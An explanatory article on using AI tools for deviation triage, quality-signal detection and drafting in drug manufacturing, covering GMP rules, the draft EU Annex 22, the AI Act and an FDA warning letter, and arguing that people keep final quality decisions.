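# AI as decision support in pharmaceutical manufacturing: sorting deviations, detecting quality signals and keeping people in charge of the decision

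## How a drug factory handles things that go wrong

Drug manufacturers use artificial intelligence (AI) for a few limited tasks in their quality systems. The software ranks reports of production problems, drafts parts of the investigations that follow, and detects early signs that a process is drifting. People still decide what each report means and whether a batch of medicine goes on sale. Manufacturers have added the software to a much older routine of records, grades and signatures, and much of its usefulness depends on how well that routine already works.

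The routine comes from good manufacturing practice (GMP), the legally backed rules for making medicines consistently and to the required quality. The European Commission's *Chapter 1 Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2013) lists the EU's basic requirements, including clearly defined processes, trained staff, records made during the work, and a full investigation of any significant deviation. A deviation is a departure from an approved procedure, limit or expected result. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, which guides the British hospital units that prepare injectable medicines, counts staff errors, equipment failures and out-of-specification test results as deviations.

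A drug manufacturer's quality unit, which is independent of production, approves or rejects procedures, materials and batches. In the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit* also gives the unit authority to review production records and make sure that any error is fully investigated. EU law adds a Qualified Person, a named individual who certifies each batch before release and has their own legal duties.

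A factory keeps the history of a batch in its batch record, on paper or in a manufacturing execution system. It keeps test results in a laboratory information system and deviations in quality management software. Someone trying to understand a single event may have to open all of them.

### Six minutes too long

The tablet factory described below is invented, as are its staff, figures and events. It records 2,000 deviations a year, 60 of them critical. One night, a mixing step with an approved limit of 15 minutes runs for 21.

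The operator stops the mixer, writes the true time in the batch record and opens a deviation record. According to the NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service, a deviation record should include a reference number, a factual description, the place and time, who found the problem, an initial assessment of its impact, a risk rating and the steps taken to make things safe. To make things safe, the shift supervisor puts the batch on hold by labelling the containers and blocking the batch in the stock system, so that nobody packs or ships it. The operator and supervisor both sign the record.

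The next morning, a quality assurance specialist from the quality unit grades the deviation, usually on a three-grade scale. The World Health Organization's *Deviation Handling and Quality Risk Management* (2013), an unofficial guidance note for vaccine makers, separates the grades by whether the event affected something critical to the product and how likely it is to harm a patient.

| Grade | When it applies | Example from the WHO note | What follows |
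|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | No effect on a quality attribute, a critical process parameter or critical equipment | Air pressure outside limits in a washing area | Immediate correction, a check that it worked, a database entry |
| Major | An effect on one of these, with harm to patients unlikely | Air pressure outside limits in an aseptic (germ-free) filling area | All of the above, a decision on the batch, a root-cause investigation, corrective and preventive action |
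| Critical | An effect on one of these, with harm to patients highly probable | Use of an expired or rejected ingredient | The same steps as for a major deviation, and possibly a recall if the batch is already on the market |

A quality attribute is a property of the product, such as its purity or how fast a tablet dissolves. A critical process parameter is a setting that can change such a property. Mixing a tablet blend with its lubricant for too long can make the tablet dissolve more slowly, so the factory lists mixing time as critical. Laboratory tests would probably catch a tablet that dissolves too slowly before any patient took it. The specialist therefore grades the deviation as major and signs. A quality manager reviews the grade and can change it.

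A production engineer leads the investigation with the specialist and a supervisor from another shift. They interview the operator and review the mixer's log. The most obvious cause is that the operator came back late. WHO recommends asking "why" up to five times in a row, and the team does so. The operator was late because she was in the next room, and she was there because the night roster assigns two rooms to one person. Her absence mattered because the mixer's timer sounds a buzzer but doesn't stop the motor.

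In the United States, the eCFR's *§ 211.192 Production record review* requires investigators to also check other batches and products that the same failure may have affected. The team finds two earlier batches that mixed for 14.8 and 14.9 minutes, just inside the limit, each with a one-line entry in the logbook. The team names the timer as the root cause and the roster as a contributing factor, and the quality unit approves the report.

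The next stage is corrective and preventive action (CAPA), the steps to remove the cause of a problem and stop it recurring. Holding the batch was only a correction, since it contained the problem but left the cause in place. The corrective action is to rewire the timer so that it stops the motor. Engineering proposes this under change control, the formal assessment, approval and recording of a change before it takes effect, and the quality unit signs the approval. As a preventive action, engineering inspects the site's other mixers for the same timer. Each action has an owner and a due date, and after three months somebody checks whether mixing times have stayed within the limit.

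Practice differs on when to close the deviation record. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service expects the responsible person to approve closure only after there is evidence that the CAPA has worked. WHO accepts moving corrective actions to a separate tracking system, so that a slow check does not keep the deviation open. The invented factory tracks them separately, and its head of quality signs the closure once the new timer is in place.

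The batch is still on hold. Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), a Qualified Person may certify a batch after an unexpected deviation if the batch meets every registered specification, the investigation was thorough, the root cause has been corrected, and a risk assessment finds a negligible effect on quality, safety and efficacy. The tablets pass their dissolution test, including on extra samples from the start and end of the run. The Qualified Person reads the investigation, certifies the batch and records the certification in a register. The warehouse then lifts the hold.

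The British medicines regulator explains in MHRA's *Handling of unexpected deviations* (2016) that repeated deviations no longer count as unexpected. Its example is a shipment labelled for storage below 25°C that reached 29°C for three days, when the manufacturer already had data showing that three months at 30°C did no harm. A Qualified Person could accept that once, if the shipper had planned the journey to keep the product cool. A company with no controls on its shipments could not keep using the same data to justify repeated deviations.

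MHRA also rules out certification by this route when nobody has identified the root cause. This condition is strict because WHO acknowledges that investigators often cannot readily find a clear cause, and under the European Commission's Chapter 1, manufacturers in that position should settle on the most likely one. An investigator with a batch on hold and no clear cause therefore has a strong incentive to write one down anyway.

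### What the first grade decides

Deviation triage is the first sorting of a deviation by severity, urgency, type and owner. In the story above, one person did it in part of a morning, using a few lines from a night shift, before any investigation. The triage also determined most of what followed. WHO does not require a root-cause investigation for minor deviations, so if the specialist had graded the overrun as minor, the factory could have corrected it, entered it in a database and stopped there, in which case nobody would have found the timer.

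Deviations are harder to grade than the definitions suggest, because the grade depends on facts about the room and the product that an operator may not think to write down. In the WHO examples, a pressure fault is minor in a washing area but major in a filling area, and poor training is minor for staff who clean the warehouse but major for those who test for sterility. Where no risk assessment exists, WHO advises treating every process parameter as potentially critical until data justify a lower rating.

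Some factories use scores to make grading more uniform. In the method that WHO describes, a team rates probability, difficulty of detection and severity, then multiplies the three numbers. Probability and difficulty of detection run from 2 to 8. Severity runs 2, 4, 6 and then deliberately jumps to 54, so that an event that could kill someone is graded critical however rare or easily spotted it is. Even with the lowest values for the other two, the score is 54 × 2 × 2 = 216, which is the threshold for a critical grade. The result still depends on the ratings people choose.

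A wrong grade can be corrected. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service has senior staff confirm or amend the grade and choose between a high-priority investigation, a low-priority one, and simply logging the event to watch for trends. Repetition should also raise the grade, since WHO treats a minor deviation as major if it recurs often enough. But someone has to notice the repetition, and if one operator writes "mixer stopped late" and another describes the same problem as "blend time near limit", a search for either phrase misses the other.

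Grading every deviation as major would tie up investigators on events that do not need them. With 250 working days a year, the hypothetical factory opens eight deviations per working day, including about one critical deviation every four working days.

### Why factories want help

Volume is the plainest reason. Someone has to read, grade and route each of those eight records, whatever else is going on that day.

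Evidence for the other reasons is thinner but consistent. For *It's not the AI,… it's the way you use it*, Mayer-Negm (2025) interviewed six senior quality professionals from five pharmaceutical organisations. They described investigations rushed to meet closing dates, root-cause analysis that stops at "human error", and records scattered over unconnected systems with no common vocabulary. Six interviews cannot establish how common these problems are, but similar complaints appear elsewhere. In *How Generative AI is Transforming Deviation Management*, a post on the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering's blog, Arora describes uneven report quality and investigators who spend more time writing and formatting than looking for causes. Most participants in one of the society's webinars named root-cause analysis as the hardest step. That webinar was about using Microsoft's Copilot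 for this work, and Arora gives no figures for the savings credited to Copilot, so the post is better evidence of what people find tiresome than evidence that Copilot solves the problem.

Several of these complaints involve findings of "human error". Joos (2020), in *Inadequate handling of deviations*, describes a case from an inspection. Staff had to transfer a batch number to the product by hand, and someone transferred it wrongly. The company recorded human error as the cause without evaluating what in the technology or the organisation might have led to the mistake. According to Gausepohl (2023), in *Insight at Second Glance*, the company then usually retrains the person, documents the training and leaves the procedure unchanged. The European Commission's Chapter 1 already requires a company to justify a finding of human error and take care that it has not overlooked a fault in the process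 or system. Neither Joos nor Gausepohl counts cases. If the invented factory had only retrained its operator, the buzzer would still be sounding in an empty room, and the deviation would recur with another operator.

### Four kinds of tool

Fixed rules are the oldest kind of decision support. A programmer writes "if mixing time exceeds 15 minutes, open a deviation and block the batch", and the software follows that instruction. The WHO score is a fixed rule that a person can work out on paper. Rules are deterministic, which means the same input always gives the same output, though that output may be wrong. Anyone can inspect the rules, but they do not cover situations their writers did not foresee.

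Statistical monitoring compares new measurements with the normal variation in earlier ones. In the invented example, the mixer usually runs for 14.0 minutes, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.2. Alarm lines commonly sit three standard deviations either side of the average, here at 13.4 and 14.6 minutes. The two earlier batches, at 14.8 and 14.9 minutes, broke no rule but fell outside these lines. A chart would have shown a quality signal (a pattern in the data that may point to a developing problem) before the 21-minute run, but it would not have shown that the timer was the cause.

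A trained classifier learns from several years of past deviations and the grades that specialists assigned to them. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its output matches those grades as closely as it can. The model then produces a grade for each new report, or a probability for each grade. If the parameters stay fixed once the model is in use, it is a static model. Classifiers can pick up on wording that no rule-writer would list, but they also learn the specialists' mistakes, because they are trained only to match the past grades.

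Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Copilot, learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage plausibly, which lets them summarise, rewrite and answer questions. In the procedure Arora describes, an investigator answers a fixed set of questions (what happened, when, who will correct it) and the model turns the answers into a report. The software can also search past deviations first and give the model the relevant ones. The danger is that the model may write a convincing root cause that no evidence supports. Mayer-Negm's interviewees did not think these models were fit to determine causes alone, and preferred to use them as a devil's advocate that offers explanations the team has not considered. The EU's draft Annex 22 would exclude them from all critical uses, though GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the European Medicines Agency is reassessing that exclusion.

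### Support and automation

Any of these tools can either support a decision or automate it. A tool supports a decision when its output informs a person, who can decide differently, and automates it when the output takes effect by itself. *Regulatory Perspectives for AI/ML Implementation in Pharmaceutical GMP Environments* (Niazi, 2025) makes a related distinction between "human-in-the-loop" systems, where a decision needs a person's explicit approval, and "human-on-the-loop" systems, which act on their own under a person's supervision. For example, software that proposes "major" for a specialist to consider when grading a deviation is decision support, but software that grades deviations and closes the minor ones overnight is automation, even if a manager looks over a summary every month.

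Whether a decision should be automated depends on how easily a person can reverse it, not on how sophisticated the tool is. The crude rule that blocks a batch after 15 minutes is fully automated, and few would object, since a person can lift a needless block the next day. Automated release is harder to justify because tablets are hard to get back once they have reached patients.

Ranking blurs the line between supporting a decision and making one. Suppose that software sorts the invented factory's eight daily reports by urgency and leaves every grade to the specialists. This is nominally decision support. But if the specialists work from the top and have time for only six, the ranking determines which two reports wait, and a critical deviation near the bottom can wait for days without anyone having chosen to leave it there.

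## Deciding which tasks AI may be given

The manufacturer has to decide what an AI tool may do before anyone builds or buys it, whether the tool ranks, drafts or grades. It can make most of this decision by answering four questions in order: what exactly the model will do, what happens if its output is wrong and nobody notices, whether that makes the use critical, and which kinds of model are acceptable for such a use.

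Annex 22, a six-page draft addition to the EU's GMP guidelines, is the closest thing to an official set of answers. In 2025, while revising Annex 11 on computerised systems, the inspectors' group at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) agreed to give AI its own annex, according to EMA's *Annual report of the Good Manufacturing and Distribution Practice Inspectors Working Group* (2026). The group wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a network of inspectorates from inside and outside Europe. The aim, according to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, was to keep standards aligned worldwide. The Commission published the draft in July 2025 and took comments until 7 October. The text may still change, especially in its treatment of language models.

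### Writing down the intended use

The intended use is a written description of what a model does, on which inputs, for which decision and for whom. Draft Annex 22 requires this description to be detailed and to cover common and rare variations in the input data, the model's limitations, and any faulty or biased inputs it may receive. Someone who knows the manufacturing process is responsible for the description, and the company must approve it before acceptance testing starts.

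An adequate description for the invented tablet factory might read as follows. The model reads the free text of each new deviation record from the tablet building and suggests a grade of minor, major or critical to the quality assurance specialist who will grade the deviation. It has no access to the batch record. Staff may not use it for complaints, laboratory results or events in other buildings, because nobody has trained or tested it on those.

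In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes what happened to a client without that last restriction. The client's tool read incident descriptions, asked the person reporting a few questions, and proposed a risk class for the quality team to approve. During a periodic review, someone sorted the results by site and noticed that one site's deviations were always rated medium or low. The model had been trained on data from a plant that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a description lacked familiar words such as "sterile", the model scored the event low, or medium at most. Some of those events should have been high risk. The client now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site it has not been trained on. This is one consultant's account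 of an unnamed client, and it includes no counts, but any classifier can fail this way when it meets a kind of report that was missing from its training data.

A task description also has to be narrow enough to test, and "deviation management" is too broad. In *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, Drapeau (2026) contrasts two tasks that use the same model and the same records. One is retrieving and summarising closed deviations that may be related, and the other is determining a probable root cause. Evidence that a model does the retrieval well is very weak evidence that it can find a cause.

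### If the output is wrong and nobody notices

This question deliberately assumes that human review has failed. Reviewers catch errors, but a manufacturer that relies on them from the start will judge almost any use of AI to be harmless. At Bhandari's client, people approved every output, including the incorrect ones.

Deciding whether AI may be given a task requires tracing what would happen if it made an error. If a drafting tool recorded the mixer's time as 12 minutes instead of 21, the description would show a run within the 15-minute limit, and a later reader would wonder why anyone had opened a deviation. That error is fairly easy to catch because the true time is in the batch record. Omissions are harder to catch. If a search tool returns five similar past cases and misses a sixth, nothing on the screen shows that the sixth exists, and a recurring fault may remain graded as minor for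 another year.

The direction of a tool's errors matters as much as their frequency, but a single accuracy figure doesn't show it. Suppose that a grading tool is 95% accurate on the invented factory's deviations. It grades 97 of the 1,940 non-critical deviations too high, and investigators waste time on them. It also grades three of the 60 critical ones too low, and the factory may never look for their causes.

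Errors that are both hard to detect and dangerous to patients deserve the most caution. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice*, the agency's page for a 2026 workshop on the draft, asks experts how manufacturers should manage the risk of such errors over a model's whole life.

### Critical uses and the models allowed in them

Under the draft, a GMP application is critical if it has a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Data integrity means, roughly, that records are complete, accurate and traceable. A tool that plays no physical part in making a tablet can therefore still be critical if it can corrupt the tablet's manufacturing record. The draft's glossary defines neither "critical" nor "direct", so the manufacturer has to justify its classification, and an inspector may disagree.

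For critical uses, the draft requires a model to be static, meaning it is fixed and does not keep learning during use, and deterministic, meaning it always gives the same output for the same input. The draft also excludes generative AI from critical uses. This family of models produces new text or images and includes large language models.

If a grading model learned every night from that day's grades, the factory would be using an untested model by the end of the week. The model would also have learned partly from its own suggestions, since specialists had accepted many of them. Both are reasons to use a static model, which doesn't learn while in use. A manufacturer can still retrain a static model, but it has to treat the new version as a change and decide whether to test again.

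Manufacturers may use generative tools in non-critical work, provided that adequately qualified and trained people are responsible for checking that the output suits its purpose. The draft's term for this is human-in-the-loop. Its other principles, including those on testing, are optional for non-critical work.

Hand-written rules fall outside draft Annex 22, which covers only models that learn their function from training data. A rule that blocks a batch when mixing exceeds 15 minutes would fall under Annex 11, even if it is critical. Control charts are harder to classify, because the draft defines machine learning as optimising a model's parameters from data, and a very literal reader could apply that definition to a chart whose alarm limits are set from past measurements.

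### Repeatable and still wrong

Determinism is the most contested of these conditions, partly because the terminology is misleading. The draft uses "probabilistic" to describe an output that may differ when the input is the same, not an output that contains a probability. A classifier that returns "critical, 82%" for the same report every time is deterministic, and the draft elsewhere calls for manufacturers to log such confidence scores.

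Repeatability also does not show that a grade is correct. A tool like the one that under-graded the packaging site could be deterministic and return the same wrong grade each time. (Bhandari does not specify what type of model it was.) Determinism does not make grading consistent across reports either, because real reports are never identical. If two operators word the same mixer fault differently, a deterministic model may give the two reports different grades and still meet the definition.

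A language model's answers vary from run to run largely because of how the software picks words, which developers can change. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, or piece of a word, and the software usually picks one at random in proportion to those probabilities. In an invented example, a model reading a deviation report gives "major" 55%, "minor" 40% and "critical" 5%. With random picking, it answers "minor" in about 40 of 100 runs. If a developer sets the software always to take the likeliest word, it answers "major" every time. Small differences can remain because computers that process many requests together may round numbers differently from one run to the next, but an operator who controls the hardware and software can largely remove those too. If the right grade was "critical", the random version is wrong in about 95 of 100 runs and the repeatable version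 is wrong every time.

The draft presents its exclusion of language models as a consequence of requiring models to be static and deterministic. A frozen language model with its randomness switched off could meet both conditions, but the draft also excludes language models by name, so a manufacturer would be unwise to rely on that setting.

Repeatability is useful because an investigator can rerun the model and see the output that a specialist saw, and because test results are easier to interpret. Drapeau describes the underlying idea as continuity, meaning that past tests support future use only if the system stays close enough to the one tested. But manufacturers already manage this with methods whose results vary. For example, they validate potency tests that use living cells by measuring the variation and setting limits on it.

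He considers other problems with language models harder, and he names four controls in the draft that are hard to apply to them. A manufacturer cannot show that its test cases were absent from training text it has never seen. A model's explanation of its answer is also generated text and may not describe how the answer was produced. A model can assign a high probability to a word even when the statement containing it is false. A supplier that hosts the model can change it without the manufacturer knowing.

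Making the output repeatable solves none of those problems. A factory can avoid the supplier's changes by running a downloaded model on its own servers, because nobody outside can alter its copy, but the other three problems remain. The draft may therefore be using one of the weaker arguments for a defensible conclusion about language models.

### The objection from industry

Drug companies would prefer rules based on risk to rules that exclude technologies by type. At a meeting in February 2026, industry associations asked for a more flexible approach, including the possible use of generative AI in critical applications if a robust risk-based framework supports it. The regulators replied that they had no position yet, according to the summary notes from EMA (2026). The consultation had drawn about 1,300 comments, and EMA reports that they suggested support for potentially allowing such tools.

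The number makes that support look like stronger evidence than it is. The Commission aimed the consultation at organisations involved in GMP and encouraged them to collect their members' comments, so the responses show what prospective users want but not that the technology is safe in critical work.

The objection is also a little unfair to the draft, which already sorts uses by risk first and excludes types of model only from critical uses. The remaining dispute is whether any set of controls could make a language model good enough for a critical use. If so, banning these models by name is too blunt, and the ban will look worse as manufacturers learn to control them. If manufacturers cannot produce evidence that the controls work, the ban avoids case-by-case arguments.

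EMA discussed this at a two-day hybrid workshop. Experts presented in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the group drafting the annex reviewed their contributions in a closed session on 1 July. Much of the discussion concerned guardrails, which are checks around a model that block or flag bad output. A simple guardrail might reject any drafted report that mentions a batch number missing from the original record.

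EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists six topics:

1. regulatory pathways for adaptive and probabilistic models
2. technical reliability and incident response
3. human oversight and accountability
4. validation and lifecycle management
5. strategic risk and compliance limits
6. cybersecurity and outsourced activities

The agenda assigned all six to speakers from industry and professional bodies, namely the European drug industry federation EFPIA, the Parenteral Drug Association and the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering. EMA had also invited academics and other regulators.

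Before the workshop, EMA circulated questions about how reliably guardrails can prevent, detect or contain invented data and wrong recommendations, what should happen when a guardrail fails, and how a guardrail can stay effective after the underlying model changes. It also asked what evidence would justify relying on guardrails, whether there are critical decisions for which no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and whether the effort could become so large that a manufacturer should not use the system. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that regulators are seriously reconsidering the exclusion, but says this is his own interpretation. EMA has said only that it is still considering the consultation's implications and expects the workshop to produce a report.

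### Where the draft stands

Annex 22 was still a consultation draft when Pharmaceutical Online published Bhandari's column on 4 November 2026. Its July 2025 exclusion of generative AI from critical uses was therefore still a proposal, not a final rule.

In February 2026, EMA expected the final document to be published by the end of the year, but its *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting on 16 June, put publication in early 2027. EMA's *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (2026) gives a target of the fourth quarter of 2026, but that is for sending a final text to the European Commission, so it is compatible with publication early the next year. The inspectors' group planned to meet on 25 and 26 November.

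Even the final annex would be guidance. The consultancy IntuitionLabs (2026) points out that manufacturers' binding GMP duties come from EU legislation, which the guidelines help to interpret. The annex could still have a wide practical reach. Drapeau notes that companies exporting to the EU are expected to follow EU GMP wherever their factories are.

### The joint principles and the AI Act

A manufacturer planning a tool now can also look at ten principles that EMA and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published together in January 2026. An FDA notice, carried as EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development*, lists them as:

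- human-centric design
- a risk-based approach
- adherence to standards
- a clear context of use
- multidisciplinary expertise
- data governance and documentation
- sound model design and development
- risk-based performance assessment
- life cycle management
- clear, essential information

According to Infor.pl's Polish commentary *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, the ten principles of good practice for using AI to create medicines are not binding and cover the whole life of a medicine, including production.

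The principles fit the first half of the procedure well. "Clear context of use" is close to intended use, and a risk-based approach has to begin with what an error would do. The principles help much less with choosing a model, since none of the ten headings excludes a technology or specifies when a language model is unacceptable. The FDA takes a similar approach in its draft guidance of January 2025, which, as Drapeau summarises it, sets out seven steps for assessing whether a model is credible in a defined context of use. For manufacturing, the agency has been more explicit about people's role than about model types. In an April 2026 warning letter, it required the quality unit to review and clear any AI output, as reported in National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026).

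The EU's AI Act of 2024, a general law on AI, places its heaviest duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Under the Act's original wording, most GMP decision support appears to fall outside that class, even though it helps to judge the quality of medicines.

Article 6 of the Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in either of two cases. The first is when the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, under listed EU product laws that require an independent assessment. The list includes medical device law, so the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group, in MDCG (2025), counts AI used in medical devices as high-risk. The list does not include the EU's medicines legislation. The second case is when the system's use appears in a separate catalogue, which includes recruitment, credit scoring and policing but not sorting deviations.

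Two exceptions are worth checking. Software that works as a safety component of a factory machine might be covered through the product laws. A deviation tool that also rated individual operators might be covered through the catalogue's entry on monitoring and evaluating workers, which is one more reason to define the intended use narrowly.

This reading is provisional. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and clarified the scope of high-risk systems and safety components. The firm's October digest adds that the Commission has consulted on guidelines for classifying systems as high-risk. A tool outside the high-risk class would still be subject to GMP.

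### Five uses

The draft does not classify common quality tasks by name. The table below classifies five of them based on the draft's wording, but another reader could reasonably classify some of them differently.

| Use | If the output is wrong and unnoticed | Critical? | Acceptable model under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting a deviation description | A false or missing fact enters the record | Usually not, if the operator's original entries stay on file and a qualified person checks the draft against them. Yes, if the draft replaces them | Language model, with that check. None that generates text if the use is critical |
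| Finding similar past cases | An investigator misses a repeated fault | Usually not, if the search is one aid among several. Yes, if an empty result counts as proof that the event is new | Language model or ordinary search, with review. Static and deterministic if critical |
| Proposing a severity grade | A serious event gets little investigation, and its batch may move on | Yes, in most designs | Static, deterministic classifier, or fixed rules under Annex 11 |
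| Flagging process drift | The process worsens until a product fails its limits | Yes, if staff rely on the flag to act. Perhaps not, if it only supplements alarms that the factory has already validated | Static, deterministic model, or a control chart |
| Releasing a batch | A defective medicine reaches patients | Yes | No model may take the decision, because EU law gives certification to a Qualified Person. A static, deterministic model may supply evidence |

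Whether AI may be given a task usually depends on what staff do with the output. A search tool's classification changes if a company revises its procedure so that "no similar cases found" is enough to rule out recurrence, even if the software stays the same. A manufacturer therefore has to repeat the classification when the work around the tool changes.

### Is a severity grade only support?

A manufacturer can make a decent case that proposing a grade is not critical. The tool only makes a suggestion, and its effect on the product looks indirect at most, because the specialist, the manager, the laboratory and the Qualified Person all come after it. If an inspector accepted that argument, the manufacturer could give the task to a language model and would not have to apply most of Annex 22.

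But much depends on the grade, because under the WHO scheme a minor deviation needs no root-cause investigation. Suppose the invented factory lifts the hold on a batch as soon as a specialist grades its deviation minor. If the model proposes "minor" for the 21-minute mixing run and the specialist agrees, the batch moves on that morning. Nobody asks for extra dissolution samples from the start and end of the run. When the Qualified Person reviews the batch, they find a one-line database entry instead of an investigation. All the later checks remain in place, but the people doing them have less information.

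The draft's structure also counts against the manufacturer. Annex 22 applies to critical applications, yet it contains clauses on models that only inform a human decision. Those clauses would have little purpose if involving a person in the decision were enough to make a use non-critical. At Bhandari's packaging site, the people involved in the decision found every wrong grade plausible.

Calling the use critical rules out language models, which may handle unfamiliar wording better than a classifier trained on one site's reports. It also means the draft's testing rules apply, and a factory with only 60 critical deviations a year will struggle to collect enough examples to satisfy them. Some manufacturers may sensibly decide that the tool is not worth the effort and leave grading to people, which is better than relabelling the tool as "support" to avoid the tests.

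A manufacturer can also redesign the task. For example, the specialist could grade each deviation first, without seeing the model's grade, and the software could flag the record for a second look only when the model's grade is higher. If the software fails to flag a record that it should have, the deviation keeps the grade it would have had without the software. This makes the argument for treating the task as non-critical much stronger, at least until specialists start grading less carefully because they expect the software to catch their mistakes.

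The tool that ranks the factory's eight daily reports needs the same scrutiny. If the shift supervisor puts every affected batch on hold before anyone reads the report, ranking a critical deviation last causes a delay. If batches keep moving until a specialist reads the report, a low ranking can let a bad batch leave the factory, which makes this use critical even though the model never proposes a grade.

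## Why a person keeps the final decision

EU law requires a Qualified Person to certify batches. For other quality decisions, a drug maker may keep people in charge for legal reasons, practical reasons or both. These reasons need to be considered separately, because evidence that a machine does better can weaken a practical reason but does not remove a legal duty.

### What US law asks of the quality unit

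The US rules, in the eCFR's *Current Good Manufacturing Practice for Finished Pharmaceuticals* (1978), give the quality unit the final decision at several points. Under § 211.22, it approves or rejects every procedure and specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Under § 211.100, it reviews and approves the written production procedures, and staff must record and justify any departure from them. Under § 211.192, it reviews and approves all production and control records for a batch before it leaves the factory.

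None of these three sections mentions a person. There was little reason to mention one when they were written in 1978, and other sections require training and enough qualified staff, which clearly implies that people do the work. Still, a determined manufacturer could argue that software run by the quality unit counts as the unit's review.

The same rules, in § 211.68, allow manufacturers to use computers that perform satisfactorily, provided that staff check them under a written programme and verify their inputs and outputs. How often staff verify these depends on how complex and reliable the system is. For some routine tasks, such as adding an ingredient or calculating a batch's yield, the rules normally require one person to do the work and another to check it. Automated equipment can do the work instead, but a person must still check it.

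That concession does not cover the master production record, the approved set of instructions that staff copy for each new batch. One person must prepare and sign it by hand, and a second must check and sign it independently.

### What the Qualified Person does personally

Under the European Commission's Annex 16, a Qualified Person must personally ensure only three things: that the manufacturer's licence permits the certification, that the company has met any extra duties under national law, and that a register records the certification.

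Another 21 matters remain the Qualified Person's responsibility, but trained staff or third parties may do the work. These include checking that the records are complete, that test results meet the specification, and that investigations have gone far enough to support certification. A Qualified Person therefore doesn't have to read every deviation report, but should know about any deviation that could affect the batch's compliance. Under Annex 16, they may rely on the company's quality system, but should have continuing assurance that this reliance is justified.

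Software is neither trained staff nor a third party, so the natural reading of Annex 16 is that an employee may use a tool to search a batch record for missing entries but still answers to the Qualified Person for the result. The annex does allow a validated computer system to do one job itself, which is to stop uncertified batches from entering saleable stock.

The table sets out the main duties. Where the rules do not mention software, the last column is an interpretation.

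| Decision | Who must make it | What a tool can do |
|---|---|---|
| Approving a procedure or specification (US) | The quality unit | Draft the text |
| Approving a master production record (US) | Two people, who both sign | Suggest the text |
| Reviewing batch records before release (US) | The quality unit | Find gaps and unusual entries |
| Checking an ingredient addition or a yield calculation (US) | One person if automated equipment did the work, otherwise a second person | Do the work |
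| Judging whether an investigation supports certification (EU) | The Qualified Person or a trained delegate | Collect the records and list what is still open |
| Certifying a batch (EU) | The Qualified Person, who signs | Supply evidence, and block the batch until certification |

### The Purolea letter

From 28 to 30 October 2025, FDA inspected Purolea Cosmetics Lab in Livonia, Michigan, which made homeopathic drugs, including treatments labelled for shingles and genital herpes. The owner told investigators that she used AI agents, software that carries out tasks with little direction, to help the company comply with FDA regulations. The agents had created its product specifications, procedures and master production or control records.

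On 2 April 2026, FDA wrote in a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), that a company may use AI to help write documents but must then review them to make sure they are accurate and comply with GMP. FDA found that Purolea had failed to do so, which violated § 211.22.

The agency also described "overreliance" on AI. Its example was process validation, the work of showing that a manufacturing process reliably gives a product of the required quality. The investigators found that Purolea had distributed its drugs without this validation. When they told the owner, she replied that she had not known it was legally required because the AI agent had never told her.

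The agents' documents left out process validation, and a reviewer could have checked every line, found no mistakes, and still missed the omission. To notice it, a reviewer has to know what GMP requires without being told by the tool.

Purolea had by then stopped making drugs. FDA wrote that if the company starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an "authorized human representative" of its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation. The 1978 rules do not explicitly require a human. FDA's statement is its reading of existing law in one case, not a new regulation, but other manufacturers would be rash to disregard it.

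Accounts of the letter differ on whether it was the first of its kind. DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026) says it was the first time FDA cited a drug manufacturer for improperly relying on AI in its GMP duties. NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026) counts it as the fourth warning letter to mention AI. Both can be right, because earlier letters concerned products that incorporate AI, according to the consultancy ProPharma's *When AI Meets CGMP* (2026).

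The letter is poor evidence about AI in a well-run factory. The investigator saw insects, filth and leaves in the building, and a loading door that opened directly from the production area to the outdoors. The company released products without testing them for microbes or reviewing their batch records, and relied on suppliers' certificates without establishing that the suppliers' tests were reliable. It would probably have received a warning letter even if it had never used AI. No tool there was sorting deviations or looking for quality signals. FDA gave no example of a false statement in an AI-written document, so the letter also provides little evidence of the agents' accuracy.

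The letter shows that FDA will apply its existing rules to AI output and that a firm is not excused from a violation because its AI tool did not flag it. It does not show that FDA is hostile to the technology, a point an attorney made to Eglovitch (2026) in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing*.

### Practical arguments and their replies

Neither the US rules nor Annex 16 specifies who must give a deviation its first severity grade. For that decision, and for many judgements made during an investigation, the argument for having a person decide has to be mostly practical.

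One argument for leaving the final decision to a person is that a model built on past cases may not recognise rare or new failures. FDA's *Considerations for Complying With 21 CFR 211.110* (2025), a draft guidance, gives an example from process control. Some manufacturers want to rely on process models, which use mathematics to predict the state of a material during production. A model of a powder mixer that assumes even mixing cannot detect that powder has begun to clump on the mixer's walls. FDA wrote that it knew of no process model that had been shown both to keep its assumptions valid in routine production and to let the manufacturer detect when one failed. An engineer can inspect the mixer directly, even without having seen powder clump there before.

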